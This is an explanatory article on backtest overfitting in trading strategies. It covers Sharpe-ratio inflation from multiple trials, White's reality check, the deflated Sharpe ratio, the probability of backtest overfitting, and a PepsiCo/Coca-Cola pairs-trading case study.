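The usual score for a trading strategy is the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above that of cash divided by the standard deviation of the returns. A year has about 252 trading days, so multiplying a daily Sharpe ratio by $\sqrt{252}$ gives the annual one. If a strategy has no skill and its returns are independent, its daily ratio over $T$ days has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt T$. The annual ratio then has a standard error of about $\sqrt{252/T}$, or one over the square root of the number of years, which is 0.45 for five years of daily returns.

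Suppose an analyst backtests 100 independent strategies, none with any skill. The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.5, so the best strategy's backtest has an expected Sharpe ratio of $2.5\times0.45\approx1.1$, even though its true Sharpe ratio is zero. A single strategy without skill would have a backtested Sharpe ratio that high only about 0.6% of the time.

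The expected best score depends on the number of strategies and the length of the test:

| Strategies without skill | 1 year | 5 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.69 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.12 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.45 | 0.72 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.72 | 0.86 |

The inflation grows slowly with the number of strategies $N$ and never exceeds $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ standard errors. Most of it comes from the first few dozen trials. With five years of data, about 50 strategies whose true Sharpe ratio is zero are enough for the expected best Sharpe ratio to reach 1. Lengthening the test reduces the inflation more than trying fewer strategies does, but halving it takes four times as many years of data.

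Similar strategies inflate the best score less, because the noise they share doesn't affect which one scores best. If every pair of the 100 strategies has a correlation of 0.75, the expected best score falls by half, to 0.56, which is about what six independent strategies would give.

The analyst may also miss a strategy that has skill. Suppose one of the 100 independent strategies has a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5 and the other 99 have true Sharpe ratios of zero. In a five-year backtest, that strategy has the highest Sharpe ratio only about 10% of the time.

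### How the trials add up

*The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a rule that trades when two moving averages of a price cross. Even the simplest form of this rule has five settings: the two averaging lengths, the thresholds for entering and leaving a trade, and the loss at which to exit. With ten values for each setting, there are 100,000 versions for a single security. Researchers who publish backtests almost never state how many versions they tried.

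Testing in time order does not prevent spurious findings if the analyst keeps revising a strategy after seeing its walk-forward results. Nikolopoulos (2026), in *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning*, shows that such adaptive search yields statistically significant backtests even when returns are unpredictable. Nikolopoulos proposes checking for this by running the whole research procedure, including the search, on synthetic data without predictability. If the procedure still produces significant walk-forward results, similar results on real data are weak evidence of predictability.

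The search also extends across researchers. *Interpretable Hypothesis-Driven Trading* (Deep, Deep and Lamptey, 2025) cites research that counted at least 316 published factors that supposedly explain differences in share returns, and an argument that a new factor should need a t-statistic above 3 instead of the usual 2. The t-statistic of a Sharpe ratio is roughly the annual ratio times the square root of the number of years, so the annual Sharpe ratio required over five years rises from 0.89 to 1.34. The paper also cites a study of 97 return predictors whose returns were 26% lower outside the original sample and 58% lower after publication. Selection explains only part of these declines, because traders also compete away a pattern once they know about it.

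Harvey (2013) proposes a "haircut" for reported Sharpe ratios that accounts for multiple tests. A simple way to compute the haircut is the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies a p-value by the number of tests. A Sharpe ratio of 1.2 over five years has a two-sided p-value of 0.0073. After 100 tests this becomes 0.73, which corresponds to a Sharpe ratio of 0.15. The correction is too harsh for similar strategies because it counts each one as a separate test.

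### White's reality check

The econometrician Halbert White published a test in 2000 that takes the resemblance into account. Let $f_{i,t}$ be the amount by which strategy $i$ beats a benchmark on day $t$, for example its return minus that of cash, or the benchmark's squared error minus the model's. Let $\bar f_i$ be its average over $n$ days. The null hypothesis is that no strategy beats the benchmark on average, and the test statistic is

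$$V=\max_i \sqrt n\,\bar f_i .$$

To find out how large $V$ gets by luck, the analyst resamples blocks of consecutive days, always taking the same days for every strategy, and computes

$$V^*=\max_i \sqrt n\,\big(\bar f_i^{\,*}-\bar f_i\big),$$

where $\bar f_i^{\,*}$ is the average in the resampled data. The p-value is the share of resamples in which $V^*$ is at least as large as $V$. Subtracting $\bar f_i$ makes every strategy equal to the benchmark in the resampled world. Using common days preserves the correlations between strategies, and using blocks preserves short-term dependence over time.

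The best Sharpe ratio among the 100 independent strategies would have to exceed about 1.47 to be significant at the 5% level, compared with 0.74 for one strategy chosen in advance. If every pair of strategies had a correlation of 0.75, the threshold would be about 1.2.

The test assumes that the differences $f_{i,t}$ are stationary, that their dependence fades as observations get further apart in time, and that errors in estimating the models' parameters are negligible. It also requires the returns of every strategy the analyst tried, including the discarded ones. The test treats bad strategies as if they performed as well as the benchmark, which makes it too strict. For example, adding 900 strategies with no realistic chance of winning to the 100 would raise the threshold from 1.47 to about 1.74 if all the strategies are independent and equally volatile.

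### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, correct for both selection and returns that don't follow a normal distribution. Their method needs only a few summary numbers about the discarded trials. The first step is to estimate the best Sharpe ratio that $N$ independent trials without skill would produce:

$$SR_0=\sqrt{V_{SR}}\,\Big[(1-\gamma)\,\Phi^{-1}\!\Big(1-\frac1N\Big)+\gamma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\Big(1-\frac1{Ne}\Big)\Big].$$

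Here $V_{SR}$ is the variance of the Sharpe ratios across the trials, $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and $\gamma\approx0.577$ is Euler's constant. The deflated Sharpe ratio then compares the winner's ratio $\widehat{SR}$ with this benchmark:

$$\mathrm{DSR}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{(\widehat{SR}-SR_0)\sqrt{T-1}}{\sqrt{1-\gamma_3\widehat{SR}+\frac{\gamma_4-1}{4}\widehat{SR}^2}}\right).$$

$T$ is the number of returns, $\gamma_3$ is their skewness and $\gamma_4$ their kurtosis (0 and 3 for a normal distribution). All the Sharpe ratios in the formula are per period, so daily returns require daily Sharpe ratios.

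Suppose the best of the 100 strategies has an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.2 over five years, with normal returns. The benchmark is 1.13, and the DSR is 0.56, compared with more than 0.99 without the correction for selection. With daily data, skewness and kurtosis usually matter less than this correction. Even a skewness of −3 and a kurtosis of 30, typical of a strategy with many small gains and a few large losses, would raise the standard error of the Sharpe ratio by only 13%.

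A DSR of 0.56 means that a strategy whose true Sharpe ratio equals the benchmark would have a 56% chance of scoring lower than the winner did. It does not mean that the winner has a 56% chance of having skill. Requiring a DSR of 0.95 is strict if the trials are independent. The winner would need a Sharpe ratio of 1.87, which the best of 100 strategies without skill would reach only about 0.15% of the time, not 5%.

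The result depends on an accurate count of trials, and near-copies of one strategy should not count separately. The formula also assumes that returns are independent over time and that the Sharpe ratio is constant. A strategy that worked for three years and then stopped violates the second assumption.

### The probability of backtest overfitting

Bailey and colleagues ask how often the strategy that wins on one half of the data falls below the median on the other half. They call this the probability of backtest overfitting (PBO) and estimate it by combinatorially symmetric cross-validation (CSCV):

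1. Put the returns of all $N$ strategies in a table, with one row per day and one column per strategy.
2. Cut the rows into an even number $S$ of consecutive blocks.
3. Choose half of the blocks, and find the strategy with the best performance on them.
4. Rank that strategy among all $N$ on the other half, where rank $N$ is the best. Divide the rank by $N+1$ to get $\omega$.
5. Compute $\lambda=\ln\frac{\omega}{1-\omega}$, which is negative if the strategy ranks below the median.
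6. Repeat for every possible choice of half the blocks. The PBO is the share of splits with $\lambda<0$.

There are 12,870 splits with 16 blocks but only six with four blocks, few enough to check by hand. The table shows the profits of three invented strategies.

| Strategy | Block A | Block B | Block C | Block D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 6 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Y | 0 | 5 | −1 | 1 |
| Z | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

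On blocks A and B, X wins with a profit of 6. On C and D it loses 2 and comes last. In the other five splits too, the strategy that wins on one half comes last on the other, so the PBO is 100%. The three strategies' totals are almost equal (4, 5 and 4), so a strategy that does well on one half must do badly on the other. If Z instead earned 4 in every block, it would win on both halves of every split, and the PBO would be 0.

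In one example from Bailey and colleagues, every selected strategy had a positive Sharpe ratio, usually between 1 and 3, on the half of the data used to select it. About 78% of these selections had a negative ratio on the other half, and the probability of backtest overfitting (PBO) was 74%. For a real investment strategy, the two figures were about 3% and 4%.

The PBO measures the quality of the selection, not the profitability of the selected model. It can be near 50% when all the candidates are about equally profitable, even though any choice would make money. It can also be near zero when every candidate loses money and one consistently loses least, so Bailey and colleagues also report the share of splits in which the selected model loses money out of sample.

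They suggest rejecting a strategy when its PBO exceeds 5%, and calculate that the standard error of the estimate is below 0.0045 with 16 blocks. That calculation treats the splits as independent, but two random splits share about half their blocks. *Avoiding Backtesting Overfitting by Covariance-Penalties* (2019) criticises CSCV for neglecting this overlap. The effect is large even in the simplest case of two strategies without skill and with independent, normal returns. If $D$ is the difference in their total profits and $s$ is the standard deviation of the difference per block, the PBO with 16 blocks is approximately $2\,\Phi\big(-|D|/4s\big)$. This is the p-value of an ordinary test for a difference between the two strategies. Over many such samples the PBO would be spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, so a single value of 0.1 or 0.9 is weak evidence about either strategy.

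CSCV also treats all blocks as interchangeable, which is reasonable only if old blocks are a fair guide to new ones. In half of its comparisons, the data used for selection are mostly later than the test data, or are an even mixture of earlier and later data. Bailey and colleagues add that dividing the data into blocks can distort the results if performance is strongly autocorrelated, especially with many blocks.

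### Choosing a validation scheme in simulated markets

Since selection inflation depends on noise, a scheme that tests on more data can reduce it. Arian, Norouzi and Seco (2024) compared k-fold, purged k-fold, combinatorial purged cross-validation and walk-forward testing on simulated prices with changing volatility, sudden jumps, speculative bubbles and regime switches. They judged each scheme by the PBO and the deflated Sharpe ratio of the strategies it selected. The combinatorial scheme, which holds out every possible pair or larger set of blocks and joins the results into several backtest paths, performed best. Walk-forward testing was the worst at preventing false discoveries.

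Test coverage probably explains part of this. With ten years of data, a walk-forward backtest that starts halfway tests on five years, and the best of 100 strategies without skill has an expected Sharpe ratio of 1.12. A combinatorial scheme tests on all ten years, which lowers that expected ratio to about 0.79. Averaging over its five or more paths also reduces some of the luck in fitting the models.

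The simulation also favours the combinatorial scheme because its regimes come from a generator with fixed rules, so a regime that appears late in the sample is likely to resemble an earlier one. Training on later data then mostly just enlarges the training set. K-fold did well in Schnaubelt's simulations for the same reason when the coefficients moved in cycles.

The advantage of combinatorial splits may not carry over to a market that drifts. These splits often train on data from both sides of the test days. In the earlier example of a steadily rising mean, this made the measured error half that of the deployed model, however wide the gap between training and test days. PBO and the deflated Sharpe ratio would not reveal this, since both use only the recorded results. A scheme can therefore rank strategies consistently and still overstate what all of them will earn. The overstatement affects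 the choice between strategies only if the drift affects them differently.

### PepsiCo against Coca-Cola

*From Cointegration to Out-of-Sample Failure* shows selection and drift in a strategy that trades PepsiCo and Coca-Cola shares. The two share prices have often moved together, so the strategy bets that an unusually wide gap between them will close. The researcher used data from 2013 to 2018 to estimate the relation between the prices, then used data from 2018 to 2023 to search 901 combinations of thresholds for opening and closing a trade. The best combination made nine trades and had a Sharpe ratio of 0.67.

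The walk-forward test described earlier seemed to confirm this, with a combined Sharpe ratio of 0.64 over its three test years. But all of the profit came from the first year, 2020, which had a Sharpe ratio of 2.14. The pandemic shock that year pushed the two prices apart, and they quickly came back together. The data behind the 0.67 include the same episode. When the researcher removed February to April 2020, the Sharpe ratio of the best combination fell to 0.28 and its profit fell from $16,941 to $5,759.

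Varying the trading costs, position limits and volatility window mostly led to the same thresholds. Every variation used the same few trades, so this apparent robustness could not show whether the pattern would recur.

The deflated Sharpe ratio, computed without the pandemic months, was 0.423. This implies a benchmark of about 0.37, which the winning combination did not reach. The benchmark is low for 901 trials because the combinations are variations on one strategy and their Sharpe ratios differ little. The best of 901 independent strategies without skill would be expected to have a Sharpe ratio of about 1.5 over the same period.

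The researcher then froze the strategy and tested it on data from 2023 onward. It opened one trade, the gap never closed, and it lost about $28,000 of its $100,000 starting capital. The estimated number of Coca-Cola units needed to offset one unit of PepsiCo had gone from 1.66 to −0.24. Two versions that kept updating this number lost about $27,000 and $33,000. One trade gives almost no information about the average return, but the change of sign suggests that the loss came from a change in the relation between the two stocks, which no correction for the number of trials could have found in the earlier data.

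### An untouched final period and live testing

Testing the chosen strategy on an untouched final period removes selection inflation because those data played no part in the choice. The score is then an unbiased estimate of the strategy's performance in that period, however many candidates the analyst tried earlier. This holds only the first time the analyst uses the period. If a bad result leads the analyst to try ten strategies without skill on the same final year, the best of them has an expected Sharpe ratio of 1.54.

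Bailey and colleagues doubt that a held-out period is often truly untouched. The data are usually public, and an experienced researcher knows how markets behaved in those years even without testing a strategy on them. Someone who designs a strategy today knows that share prices crashed and recovered in 2020, and may prefer rules that would have survived it. Holding out data also means fitting the model without the most recent observations, which are often the most relevant.

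The final test is noisy as well. A Sharpe ratio estimated from one year of returns has a standard error of about 1, so a one-sided test at the 5% level would detect a true ratio of 1 only about 26% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time requires about six years of data. Deep and colleagues ran 34 successive test periods on 100 US shares and obtained a Sharpe ratio of 0.33, with a p-value of 0.34. If the true ratio were 0.33, the expected t-statistic would reach 1.96 only after about 35 years of data.

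Live testing takes just as long, but it removes the researcher's hindsight. It also measures costs that researchers have to assume in a backtest, such as the effect of the strategy's own orders on the price. Selection can still inflate the results, though. If a firm runs 20 strategies live for a year and keeps the best, that strategy's result for the year is inflated, and only the following year's result is a fair test of the choice.
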